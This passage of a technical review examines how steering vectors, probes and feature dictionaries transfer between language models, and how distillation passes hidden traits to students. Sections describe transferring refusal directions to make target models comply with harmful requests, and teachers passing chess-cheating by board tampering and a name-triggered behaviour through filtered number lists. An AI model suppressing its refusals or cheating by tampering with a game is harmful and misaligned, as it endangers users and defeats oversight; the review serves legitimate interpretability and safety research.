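Their larger test covers 13 traits and opinions, including narcissism, openness, a preference for short-term reward, and the belief that no humans are watching. Each question offers two answers, and the score is the difference between the model's scores for them:

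m = score(answer that shows the trait) − score(the other answer)

Bello and colleagues steered the 9B model with its own vector and with one from the 2B model, then correlated the two sets of scores across questions at each steering strength. The average correlations ranged from 0.73 for short-term reward to 0.98 for the belief about not being watched. They take this as evidence that the transferred vectors are about as effective as the 9B model's own.

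Correlations can be high even when the transferred vector has no effect. Suppose three questions have scores of 5, 0 and −5 without steering. The 9B model's own vector raises each score by 2, to 7, 2 and −3, while the transferred vector leaves them unchanged. The correlation between the two sets of steered scores is still one, because the differences between questions are the same in both sets. At a steering strength of zero, the correlation must be one because both sets come from the same unsteered model.

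Such a failure would increase the average squared difference between the two sets of scores, which is small, between 0.005 and 0.096. But the difference would also be small if neither vector had much effect, and the published table doesn't give the size of the effect. Comparing the transferred vectors with random vectors of the same length would be a better test.

The choice of layers may have hindered the transfer. Bello and colleagues describe matching layers by relative depth, which would pair layer 20 of the 2B model with layer 32 of the 9B, but their training details list layer 20 for both.

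### Probes for topics and for wrong answers

Chen and colleagues tested probes on eight two-way classification tasks, using Pythia 70M as the source and Pythia 160M as the target. A probe trained on the 70M model and applied through the downward map was about as accurate as one trained directly on the 160M model, although its training used none of the 160M model's activations or any labels for them.

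They also tried probes that use only 1 to 50 entries from the 70M's sparse autoencoder, chosen because their average activations differed most between the two classes. Without retraining, these probes did much better than probes on randomly chosen entries for most tasks, but they did poorly at identifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining the probes on the same entries restored accuracy to roughly the level achieved with an autoencoder trained on the 160M. This suggests that the entries still carried the information after the transfer, but the old weights and cut-off no longer fitted it. The results for GPT-2 were similar.

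A researcher who tested only the original probe would have concluded that the map had lost these concepts. But retraining the probe requires labelled examples from the target model, which removes much of the convenience of transfer.

Sudakov and colleagues transferred a less obvious concept: whether a model is about to answer a trivia question wrongly. They trained linear probes on each model's activations for questions from TriviaQA, a public dataset with reference answers. They then chose the best layer and used MATCHA to apply the probe to other models. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen case from one class above a randomly chosen case from the other. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

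| Method | Same number of layers | Probe from the shallower model | Probe from the deeper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-V | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| Relative depth, MATCHA's feature map | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| MATCHA | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |

The groups depend on layer count, not parameter count, so Qwen 2.5 3B, with 36 layers, counts as larger than Qwen 2.5 7B, with 28. MATCHA's advantage over matching by relative depth is 0.03 to 0.04 in two groups, but only 0.004 in the middle group, which is less than the variation between training runs.

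Results also vary widely between model pairs. Probes taken from Gemma 2 2B reached only 0.57 to 0.64 through MATCHA, depending on the model they were applied to. The full method helps on average, but no method is reliably best for a given pair. Across the 42 pairs, the full method gave the best result in nine, and a version without its nonlinear part did so in eleven.

These figures compare the maps with each other and with guessing, but they don't show how much accuracy a probe loses when transferred from its own model to another. An AUC below 0.7 is too low for detecting individual wrong answers. Some trivia questions are hard for nearly every model, so a transferred probe could beat chance by recognising obscure questions rather than detecting the particular model's uncertainty. Testing the probe on questions that only one of the two models answers correctly would distinguish these explanations.

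### Whole dictionaries of features

Transferring a complete sparse autoencoder tests thousands of concepts at once. Chen and colleagues used their pair of maps to run each smaller model's autoencoder on the larger model. The table gives the share of variance that the reconstruction does not capture, and the rise in next-token loss when the model continues from the reconstruction. "Original" means the autoencoder running on the model it was trained on.

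| Models | Variance missed, original | Variance missed, transferred | Rise in loss, original | Rise in loss, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The transferred autoencoders work better than random ones but are too inaccurate to use as they are. In Pythia 160M, the transferred autoencoder raises the loss from 3.14 to 5.30, which is like going from an even choice among 23 tokens to one among 200.

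For Gemma, the combined damage is roughly the sum of the parts: 0.30 from the round trip through the maps, 0.50 from the autoencoder on the 2B, and 0.85 from the two together. For the other pairs, the combined damage is much larger than the sum. In GPT-2, the round trip alone causes only 0.04 and the autoencoder alone 0.08, but together they cause 0.96. This is probably because the mapped activations differ slightly from those the autoencoder was trained on, so it activates the wrong entries.

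The transferred autoencoder is more useful as a starting point for training. For Pythia 160M, it explained about 90% of the variance after 30 to 50% less compute than an autoencoder trained from scratch, including the compute used to fit the map. This saving assumes that the smaller model's autoencoder already exists. Chen and colleagues estimate that training it takes about two-thirds as much compute as training the larger model's autoencoder from scratch, so training it only for this purpose would use more compute than it saves. For small dictionaries, fitting the map can also take more compute than the transfer saves. The new autoencoder also inherits entries that never activate.

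Chen and colleagues then looked at which dictionary entries kept their function. They separated structural entries, which respond to grammar or punctuation, from semantic ones, which respond to meaning. They had a chat model rewrite each sentence five times with the same grammar but unrelated content, so "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". An entry that responds to the last comma in a list is active in both versions and counts as structural, while an entry for food is active only in the first and counts as semantic.

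Chen and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation on each token by its effect on the score of the actual next token, then correlated these products between the smaller and larger models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. They suggest that a larger model may use its additional dimensions mainly for more specific meanings, while handling grammar in much the same way.

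They also point out a simpler explanation, which is that structural features are active more often and account for more of the variation in activations, so a map fitted by squared error preserves them first. This would also be consistent with the results for German and Greek. If this is right, the pattern reflects what the map was fitted on more than how the two models differ. Comparing structural and semantic features that are active equally often would help to decide between the explanations.

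The classification wrongly counts an entry as structural if the entry responds only to a word such as "but", because the rewriting leaves such words in place.

A few features with specialised functions also kept those functions after transfer from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Two of them appear to adjust how confident the model's prediction is, and they kept the properties that identify such features. Another makes an attention head (one of attention's parallel units) attend to the marker at the start of the text, effectively switching the head off. After the transfer, it still did this to one head in the larger model, but it also had the opposite effect elsewhere. A feature can therefore keep its old function and gain another, which a test of the old function alone would miss.

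### The refusal direction

Bello and colleagues transferred refusal directions between the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, from each model to the other. They report that a transferred direction changed refusals as much as the target model's own. The experiment shows that the transferred direction has an effect, but it is weak evidence that the effect is equally large, because each point on their curves averages only 15 responses. With 15 yes-or-no judgements, a rate near one half has a standard error of 13 percentage points, and two such rates would have to differ by about 36 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

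The measurement is also indirect. Bello and colleagues first asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 whether the model had refused, but GPT-4.1 answered "no" regardless of the response, so they had it judge whether each response was harmless instead. An incoherent answer can be harmless without being a refusal, and some of the published examples are partly garbled.

Sudakov and colleagues tested many more models and prompts. They transferred refusal directions between all 42 pairs, using maps fitted without refusal data. They evaluated the results on three public sets of 100 to 387 harmful requests each, with a separate safety classifier as the judge. On all three sets, MATCHA suppressed refusals more on average than the other maps did.

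The results for individual pairs range from almost no effect to the loss of most refusals, and whether two models belong to the same family does not reliably predict the result. On the largest set, a direction transferred between two Qwen models led the target to comply with only about 6% of requests, while one transferred from a Qwen model to a Llama model led the target to comply with about 90%. For a single target, compliance varied from 8 to 80% depending on the source of the direction. The 80% result shows that a transferred direction can affect that target's refusal mechanism, so its low scores reflect the map or the source's direction.

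Some of the successes may not be transfers of the concept. Sudakov and colleagues chose the strength and sign of each intervention by testing what worked best on separate prompts. In six pairs, the best setting for MATCHA pushed activations towards the refusal direction instead of away from it, which should have produced more refusals. In three of those pairs, the target still complied with a third or more of the requests on the largest set. The vector may simply have disrupted the model enough to stop it refusing. All six cases used directions from the two smaller Qwen models.

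The ranking of the maps also depends on this tuning. When Sudakov and colleagues kept the strength that had worked in the source model, MATCHA came first in 9 of the 42 pairs on one test set, while a plain neural network that ignores how the layers are arranged came first in 15.

Affine maps were less successful in a parallel study by Oozeer and colleagues, which mainly used a nonlinear map. Bello and colleagues note that its results for affine maps were mixed or negative. Oozeer and colleagues fitted their maps on the same data that produced the steering vectors, while Bello and colleagues fitted theirs on general text, so the results are not directly comparable.

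### Results by concept

| Concept | Source and target | Transferred vector or probe | Comparison | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in German | Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 83% of replies | Target's own: 85% | Chen and colleagues |
| Replying in Greek | Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 4% | Target's own: 87% | Chen and colleagues |
| Replying in Greek | Gemma 2 9B to 2B | 48% | Target's own: 85% | Chen and colleagues |
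| Replying in French | Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 69% | Target's own: 9%, probably faulty | Chen and colleagues |
| Format of a reply | Gemma 2 2B to 9B, chat versions | Mostly weak | Never better than the target's own | Chen and colleagues |
| Eight classification tasks | Pythia 70M to 160M | Similar accuracy with a probe on full activations | Target's own probe | Chen and colleagues |
| Thirteen traits and opinions | Gemma 2 2B to 9B | Scores correlate at 0.73 to 0.98 with those under the target's own vector | No random-vector baseline | Bello and colleagues |
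| Wrong answers to trivia questions | 42 pairs from three families | AUC of 0.66 to 0.69 | Other maps: 0.55 to 0.66; guessing: 0.5 | Sudakov and colleagues |
| Refusal | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, both directions | Similar effect | Target's own, 15 responses per point | Bello and colleagues |
| Refusal | 42 pairs from three families | From almost no effect to the loss of most refusals | Better on average than other maps | Sudakov and colleagues |

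## What a transfer result shows about where a concept is represented

If a direction taken from one model steers another, this suggests, but does not prove, that both models represent the concept in matching form at the chosen layers. Huang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from eleven concepts and three open chat models (Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). Seven concepts, such as corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth), come from two-choice questions about a model's behaviour. The other four are harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear.

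The results for harmfulness do not by themselves show that the models represent the concept in similar ways. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to at most 4% of 50 dangerous requests. With a vector from another model, the average was 94%, close to the 95% they reached with their own vectors. But Huang and colleagues fitted the map between models on the texts that define the concept, and a map fitted this way can reproduce the target model's own vector even if the two models have nothing in common.

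### How a map can supply the concept

Put the source model's activations on n texts into the rows of a matrix X_s, and the target's activations on the same texts into the rows of X_t. Huang and colleagues use least squares, without a bias, to find the matrix T that brings X_s T closest to X_t. If there are fewer texts than source coordinates, and no source activation is a weighted sum of the others, the fit is exact:

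X_s T = X_t

A difference-in-means vector is a weighted sum of activations. With m pairs of texts, each text that has the concept gets a weight of 1/m and each text that lacks it gets −1/m. If c is the list of these weights, the source's vector is cᵀX_s and the target's is cᵀX_t. Mapping the source's vector gives

(cᵀ X_s) T = cᵀ (X_s T) = cᵀ X_t

which is the target's own vector. The source's representation of the concept has dropped out of the result.

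For example, suppose the target's activation is (4, 3) on a cheerful text and (1, 2) on a gloomy one, a difference of (3, 1). Suppose the source's activations on the same texts are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which distinguish the texts but contain nothing about mood. Least squares gives a T with rows (4, 3), (1, 2) and (0, 0), which maps the source's difference, (1, −1, 0), to (3, 1). If random numbers replaced the source's activations, their difference would also map to (3, 1).

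The datasets in Huang and colleagues' study are small enough for this to happen. The two Llama models have 4,096 coordinates and Qwen2 7B has 3,584. The two-choice concepts have 290 to 1,000 examples each, and the other four have 128 to 204. Even if every example contributes two texts, the largest set has 2,000 texts, which is fewer than the number of coordinates in any of these models.

The leak is slightly different for harmfulness and the other three concepts in its group. Huang and colleagues define these vectors as the main axis of the differences within pairs, not as their mean. The main axis is also a weighted sum of the differences, but the weights depend on the source's activations. An exact map therefore returns a weighted sum of the target's differences, using the source's weights. This sum may not equal the target's own main axis, but it consists entirely of the target's contrasts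 between the two kinds of text.

The published scores are consistent with this explanation. For the two-choice concepts, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the answer expressing the concept. Across the 42 combinations of concept, source and target, the score with a transferred vector differs from the score with the target's own vector by 0.4 percentage points on average, and never by more than 2.1. On the survival instinct questions, Llama 2 scores 60.00% with its own vector, 59.95% with the one from Qwen2 and 59.97% with the one from Llama 3.1. An exact fit would produce this agreement for any source model, although Huang and colleagues interpret it as successful transfer.

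The leak may also explain Huang and colleagues' finding that a weak model's vector can control a stronger model. A harmfulness vector from Qwen2 0.5B made Qwen2 7B give harmful answers to 86 or 88% of the requests (the paper gives both figures), although the small model's own rate never exceeded 54%. This map was also fitted on the concept's own texts. The 128 pairs contain only 256 texts, fewer than the small model's 896 coordinates, so the vector could have come from the 7B model's activations rather than the small model's. That would explain why it worked better in the 7B model than in the 0.5B model.

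Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, warns that a map with too much capacity, such as a deep network, can create the target's structure from an unrelated source. Even a single matrix has too much capacity when it is fitted to few enough texts.

### Fitting the map on other concepts

Huang and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they fitted T on the texts for one concept and used it to transfer the vector for another. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for each pair of models.

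| Source and target | No steering | Target's own vector | T fitted on harmfulness texts | T fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Llama 2 | 0 | 96 | 96 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 to Llama 2 | 0 | 96 | 96 | 36 |
| Llama 2 to Qwen2 | 0 | 88 | 90 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 to Qwen2 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 32 |
| Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 | 4 | 100 | 96 | 38 |
| Qwen2 to Llama 3.1 | 4 | 100 | 98 | 64 |
| Average | 1 | 95 | 94 | 51 |

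About half of the effect remains. Even in the weakest result, 16 of 50 answers (32%) were harmful, where none had been before. The vectors clearly have an effect, but it is less clear that they work by conveying harmfulness. Huang and colleagues chose the multiplier by hand for each pair, in one case using five times the value they had used with the other map, and they did not test random vectors for this concept. A strong enough push in an arbitrary direction might stop a model from refusing, which may also explain the refusal transfers that worked with the wrong sign.

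The drop to 51% is ambiguous too, because this map, like the one Gan and colleagues fitted on 100 prompts, loses any part of a vector outside the span of its training activations. If the training texts came from happiness, fear or fairness, their activations spanned at most about 400 of the source model's roughly 4,000 dimensions. The map may therefore have lost some of the harmfulness direction even if both models represent harm in the same way. Chen and colleagues and Bello and colleagues avoided both the leak and the limited span by fitting their maps on large amounts of general text.

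The two-choice concepts transfer better. On average, the target's own vector raises the score by 11.7 points, and a vector moved with another concept's map raises it by 10.0. This second gain is the study's best evidence for shared structure. Its strength depends on how unrelated the other concepts were, since corrigibility, survival instinct and coordination with other AI systems all concern an AI's attitude to human control. The average gap between the two scores grows from 0.4 to 3.8 points, as expected if the exact fit had been hiding real differences between the models.

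Huang and colleagues' random control is weaker than it looks. When they replaced T with a random matrix, the two-choice scores all ended up between 36 and 60%. Vectors with no effect would have left the scores at their unsteered values, which ranged from 9 to 92%, so these vectors probably disrupted the models, likely because they were too long. Their published distances between T and a random matrix match those expected for a matrix whose entries have a variance of one, and multiplying by such a matrix makes a vector about 60 times longer.

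The same distances cast doubt on their explanation for why one T works for many concepts. They argue that the matrices fitted on different concepts are nearly the same, citing scores of 0.87 to 0.95 on a similarity index designed for images, where 1 is a perfect match. But the matrices from Llama 2 to Qwen2 are on average 574 apart (the square root of the summed squared differences), almost as far as two unrelated matrices of the same size would be (about 600). Their distance from the random matrix implies that each has a size of about 430. The steering results can still hold, since they depend only on the directions that the two sets of texts share.

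### Stitching between networks that use different information

Researchers who stitch networks together often take success as a sign that the networks capture similar information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), Smith, Mannering and Marcu tested this assumption on image classifiers, where they could control what information each network had.

One network was trained to classify plain patches of colour and another to classify greyscale handwritten digits. Both networks were then frozen, and only a map between them was trained, so that each colour would be classified as a particular digit. The joined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every layer tested, compared with the digit network's 99% on its own digits. The colour patches contained no shapes, so the first network could not have passed on information about shape.

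The method also works without a first network. Smith and colleagues generated a random vector for each class, scattered points around it, and fed these points through a trained map into the digit network, again with full success. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the artificial activations failed at the two earliest positions but reached 97 to 100% accuracy from the third onwards, compared with the network's 76% on real photographs. Smith and colleagues also joined the early layers of an ImageNet network to the end of a birdsong classifier. When joined at the last position, the combined network classified photographs from ten classes with 88% accuracy, while the birdsong network's accuracy on birdsong was 78%.

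They think these stitches succeed because the activations form well-separated clusters. The map only has to move each cluster into a region that the second network assigns to the right class. Accuracy fell when they added enough noise to make the clusters overlap. Successful stitching of this kind therefore shows that the first network separates the classes, but it doesn't show which properties of the input the network uses to do so.

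This matters for the Platonic representation hypothesis, the broader claim by Huh and colleagues (2024) that networks with different training data, objectives and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huang and colleagues present their transfers in light of this hypothesis. Smith and colleagues reply that stitching also works between networks trained on ImageNet, birdsong and random noise, which can hardly share a model of reality. They acknowledge that Huh and colleagues rely mainly on comparisons of structure and use stitching only as supporting evidence. Their experiments therefore remove that support but don't show that the hypothesis is false.

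The objection applies less directly to most language-model maps. Smith and colleagues trained their map on class labels, an approach called task loss matching. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts this with direct matching, which fits the map to the second network's activations on the same input. Nearly all the language-model maps described so far use direct matching. If there are many more texts than coordinates, made-up clusters could not produce a directly matched map that also works on held-out text, because they contain no information about how the target's activations vary within a cluster. With few texts, direct matching loses this advantage, as the leak in Huang and colleagues' main experiment shows.

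An earlier paper, *Model Stitching* (2023), found that a layer could be interchanged with a much wider range of layers than expected. On the usual view that each layer discards some detail from the image, only a few nearby layers should have worked. The paper still prefers stitching to geometric measures because accuracy is easier to interpret. It suggests that some networks may keep most of the detail throughout, but Smith and colleagues' results support a different explanation, that a trained map can connect layers that represent different things.

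Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter stitching test. For each real image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's activation nearly matches its activation on the real image. They fit the map on these synthetic images, using the second network's response to each one as the target, and then test the joined network on real images.

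If the first network uses only colour and the second only shape, a synthetic image may have the right colour and no digit. The first network's activation is the same as for the real image, but the second network's response is different, so a map fitted on the synthetic images should do badly on real ones. Athanasiadis and colleagues report that the test exposes differences that ordinary stitching misses, including those between ordinary classifiers and classifiers trained to resist adversarial images. The test requires the second network's responses rather than true class labels, which would be the same for both versions of an image. Their experiments cover only image classifiers. A version for language models would need different texts, or artificial inputs, that the source model represents in the same way.

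### Why a transfer can fail

A transfer can fail even when the target has the concept. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, or fitted the map on too little relevant text, as probably happened with Greek in Gemma 2. The source may have too few coordinates to produce the direction. The transferred vector may also be in a form that the target's later layers don't use.

Han gives a simple reason why matching geometry is not enough. Let h be an activation and W the weights that read it. If Q is a rotation, rotating the activation and counter-rotating the weights leaves the result unchanged:

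(h Q)(Qᵀ W) = h W

If the activation rotates but W stays the same, the result usually changes. Many similarity measures cannot detect this. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, takes two sets of activations, measures how similar the texts are to one another within each set, and compares the two patterns of similarity. Rotation does not change these similarities, so CKA stays at its maximum of 1 whether or not the weights have rotated too.

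Han damaged some layers of a language model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, and retrained them to restore the original geometry of their activations. Their CKA similarity to the original layers returned to about 0.99, but perplexity, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same loss, remained between 100 and 10,000 times that of the original model. Retraining the damaged layers to match the original's output probabilities instead brought perplexity back to within about 1%. This comparison may exaggerate the difference between the two methods, because the activation training used only the last token of each text. When Han matched output probabilities at the last token alone, perplexity also stayed more than 700 times that of the original.

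In a second experiment, Han altered layers in copies of the same model by varying amounts and transplanted the altered layers into the original without a map. A transplant counted as successful if it less than doubled the perplexity, and 64% of the 135 transplants succeeded. Transplants with low CKA almost always failed, but transplants of layers 20 and 21, out of 24, failed even when CKA was about 1.00.

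Han attributes this to layers close to the output amplifying small mismatches. CKA may also be insensitive to small but important errors. The error left after the best rotation predicted graft quality better than CKA did, with a correlation of −0.76 compared with 0.59. The donors were all altered copies of the host, so the successes provide little evidence about transfer between unrelated models. The failures are more informative because they occurred between models with the same architecture and most of the same weights. A failed transfer between two separately trained models is therefore weak evidence that one of them lacks a concept.

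Transfer can weaken even within a single model, where no map between models is involved. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for a compact part of the activation that several later computations use. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3 8B, on tasks about relations between objects, the contents of a program's memory, and logical proofs. To test a candidate, they took the compact part from one text, inserted it while the model processed another, and checked whether the answer changed to match.

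Each swap was scored on whether the intended answer changed, whether unrelated information stayed the same, and whether irrelevant details from the first text stayed out. The average of the three scores was 0.88 when both texts came from the same type of task, 0.78 when they came from different types, and 0.53 for random codes of matched strength. A swap with no effect would average 0.67, because it would score 0 on the first measure and 1 on the other two. The random codes therefore did worse than a swap with no effect, and the codes from a different type of task beat it by only 0.11.

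Ma and colleagues say the transfer that remains between task types may come from partly shared structure or from the receiving layer's general compatibility with such codes. The same two explanations apply to a vector moved between models. To test whether later computations normally use the code, Ma and colleagues blocked the internal paths that appeared to carry it. This removed 75% of the effect, while blocking matched control paths removed 15%.

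### Where an intervention works and where the concept is

Even a well-controlled effect can suggest the wrong location for a concept. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described one way this happens in activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activation on one text with the corresponding part from another.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and later layers read only the second. The first is 1 on texts with the concept and −1 on texts without it, while the second is 0 on all ordinary text. Replacing the whole activation (−1, 0) with (1, 0) doesn't change the output. Replacing only the component along the direction (1, 1) changes that component from (−0.5, −0.5) to (0.5, 0.5), so the activation becomes (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0. The direction therefore appears to carry the concept, although the model never uses it on ordinary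 text.

A transferred steering vector can have the same fault, since to have an effect it needs only some component along a direction that the later layers use. In a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued that Makelov's definition of an illusion would also count some sound explanations. They also argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues had found in practice came from how that group trained and evaluated its interventions. In the example above, comparing the partial replacement with replacement of the whole activation is enough to reveal the problem.

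Hase and colleagues found a related mismatch in 2023 between locating facts and editing them. A tracing method had identified the layers that seemed most important for recalling a fact, but its results did not predict which layer's weights were best to edit to change that fact. In one variant of the task, the tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted success much better.

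The results of both methods could be accurate because they measure different things. Tracing tests which layers matter when the model recalls the fact, and editing tests which layers can be changed to override that recall. Each layer adds to a running total, so a change at any of many layers can affect the answer.

For the same reason, a successful transfer locates a concept only within a range of layers. It suggests that the source has added the concept to its residual stream by the layer where the researcher measures it, and that some of the target's layers after the insertion point respond to it. Huang and colleagues took their two-choice vectors from layer 13 in the Llama models and layer 18 in Qwen2, but the models may have computed these concepts at those layers or many layers earlier. For harmfulness, Huang and colleagues added vectors at several neighbouring layers at once, which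 widens the range further.

### Controls for a convincing test

Each explanation of a success or a failure predicts something different, so a researcher can test them separately.

| Result | Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The models arrange the concept in a similar way | Fit the map on plenty of text unrelated to the concept, and check that the vector still works |
| Success | The map supplies the concept | Repeat the whole procedure with random vectors in place of the source's activations; the transfer should now fail |
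| Success | Any strong push changes the behaviour | Try random vectors of the same length, vectors for other concepts, and the transferred vector with its sign reversed |
| Success | The target's later layers respond to the vector but do not normally use that direction | Block the paths that seem to carry the effect, and check whether ordinary behaviour changes too |
| Failure | The target lacks the concept | Look for it with a probe and a steering vector made from the target itself |
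| Failure | The layers do not match | Repeat the transfer across many pairs of layers |
| Failure | The fitting text does not cover the concept | Add varied text from the same subject area, keeping the test examples out |
| Failure | The source has too few coordinates | Map the target's own vector down to the source and back, and check whether it still steers |
| Failure | No later computation reads the concept there | Check whether the target's own vector also fails to steer, although a probe can detect the concept |

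Testing with random source vectors takes little compute and would have settled the main doubt about Huang and colleagues' first experiment. If random vectors transfer as well as a real model's activations, the source model has contributed nothing beyond the labels on the texts.

Adding text from the concept's subject area can bring the leak back, so the researcher needs many more texts than coordinates and should fit the map without the examples that define the vector. The researcher also needs to choose the multiplier and its sign using separate prompts or the source model, so that the choice does not depend on the test results.

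Ma and colleagues' experiments suggest also testing a transferred concept in more than one use. Two program states can return the same value for a stored number but different values after the next instruction, so a test that checks only the stored number would treat them as equal. Similarly, a transferred harmfulness vector that only makes a model answer dangerous requests may have weakened refusal without conveying anything about harm. Asking the model Zhao and colleagues' question, whether a request could cause harm, would help distinguish weakened refusal from a transferred concept of harm.

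## Passing a concept on through training data

An activation map transfers a concept that a researcher has already found, and it leaves the target model's weights unchanged. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. This changes the student's weights and doesn't require anyone to choose a concept. Developers often use distillation to pass a large model's abilities to a smaller one, but the student can also acquire traits that nobody meant to pass on, sometimes from text with no visible connection to those traits.

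Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, distinguish two forms. In hard-label distillation, the teacher writes text and the student learns to predict it. In soft-label distillation, the student learns the probabilities that the teacher assigns to all possible next tokens. If the teacher's probabilities are p_T, the student's are p_S, and the teacher wrote token w, typical losses at one position are

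hard: −log p_S(w)  and  soft: −Σ_v p_T(v) log p_S(v)

Soft labels carry more information per token than hard labels. For example, a teacher that wrote 412 may have given 87 almost the same probability, and only the soft label shows this.

### A preference carried by numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a teacher model can pass on a trait to a student through data unrelated to that trait, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers give the teacher a hidden instruction saying that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student, which starts from the same model as the teacher, on the remaining replies, leaving out the instruction. Finally,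 they ask the student for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but in the open model Qwen2.5 7B they found it for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix). The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student trained with a rank-1 LoRA adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained.

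The usual control is a student trained in the same way on numbers from a teacher without the trait. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, long training damaged general language ability about equally in both groups of students, but the control students did not acquire the preference. The effect therefore comes from the teacher's trait rather than from training on numbers.

Harmful traits can also transfer, and Cloud and colleagues' original experiments included misaligned behaviour. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat at chess against an engine it could beat only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the board. The teacher then wrote 100,000 number lists. Students trained on these lists with soft labels tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the same model before training. Students trained on numbers from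 an unsteered teacher, or from teachers steered with random vectors, tried to cheat in at most 7% of games.

A conditional behavior can transfer too. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on number lists the teacher generated answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none with a man's name. The rate was 20% for women's names that the teacher had not seen in training.

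### One small step from the same weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why unrelated data can be enough. The core of the argument is short if the student learns by minimising squared error. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both models start, and θ₀ + Δ_T the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. Write f for a model's outputs on the training inputs, and J for the matrix that gives the rate at which each output changes with each weight at θ₀. If Δ_T is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J Δ_T. One gradient step of size η therefore changes the student's weights by

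Δ_S ≈ η Jᵀ J Δ_T

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η ‖J Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student cannot move away from the teacher, and moves towards it if the trait has changed the teacher's outputs at all. Suppose the teacher acquired the trait through one small gradient step on a trait loss L, so that Δ_T = −ε∇L. The student's step then lowers L by about (η/ε)‖J Δ_T‖², so the student improves on a task that does not appear in its training data.

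For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at zero. Its public output is 2a + b, and its trait is a. The teacher's training raises a by 0.1, which raises its public output by 0.2. The student starts as the same model and trains only on the teacher's public output. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, its weights change by 0.1 × 0.2 × (2, 1) = (0.04, 0.02), so it acquires 40% of the teacher's trait. If the student's public output is instead −2a + b, it still starts at zero and the gap is still 0.2, but the weights change by (−0.04, 0.02), so the student's trait moves away from the teacher's.

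The theorem holds whatever the training inputs are about, so filtering out mentions of cats doesn't help. But it assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, that the teacher has moved only slightly, and that the student takes one small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result that doesn't guarantee later steps will stay aligned with the teacher's change. A larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but it can also reduce the share of that change the student recovers over many training steps.

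Experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, support the theorem in small networks. The student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs, which have no assigned meaning, but still acquires the teacher's trait. Cloud and colleagues found that one plain gradient step can be enough for this transfer. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) tests longer training on the same task and concludes that gradient alignment persists and contributes to the transfer.

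The theorem fits the best-known experiment less well. In that experiment, a hidden instruction makes the teacher express a love of cats. The teacher has the same weights as the student before training, so its weight change, Δ_T, is zero. The argument applies only if some small change in the weights would have the same effect as the instruction.

### The teacher's instruction as a steering vector

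Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a vector that accounts for much of the instruction's effect. It is the difference between the model's mean activations with the cat instruction and with a neutral one. When they added this vector to the model's activations in place of the instruction, the model produced number lists that still passed on the preference. When they kept the instruction but ablated the vector, the lists passed on almost none of it.

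Fine-tuning then gives the student a similar vector. During training, the average shift in the student's activations became increasingly aligned with the teacher's vector, while the cosine similarity for control students stayed at about 0.1. Restoring the student's activations to their original values along the direction of its own average shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour, so the vector is a large part of the mechanism but not all of it.

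This also explains why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't. Across 16 animals, how well a preference transferred correlated at 0.75 with how well a steering vector could produce it directly. Preferences for the four animals where steering never worked did not transfer at all.

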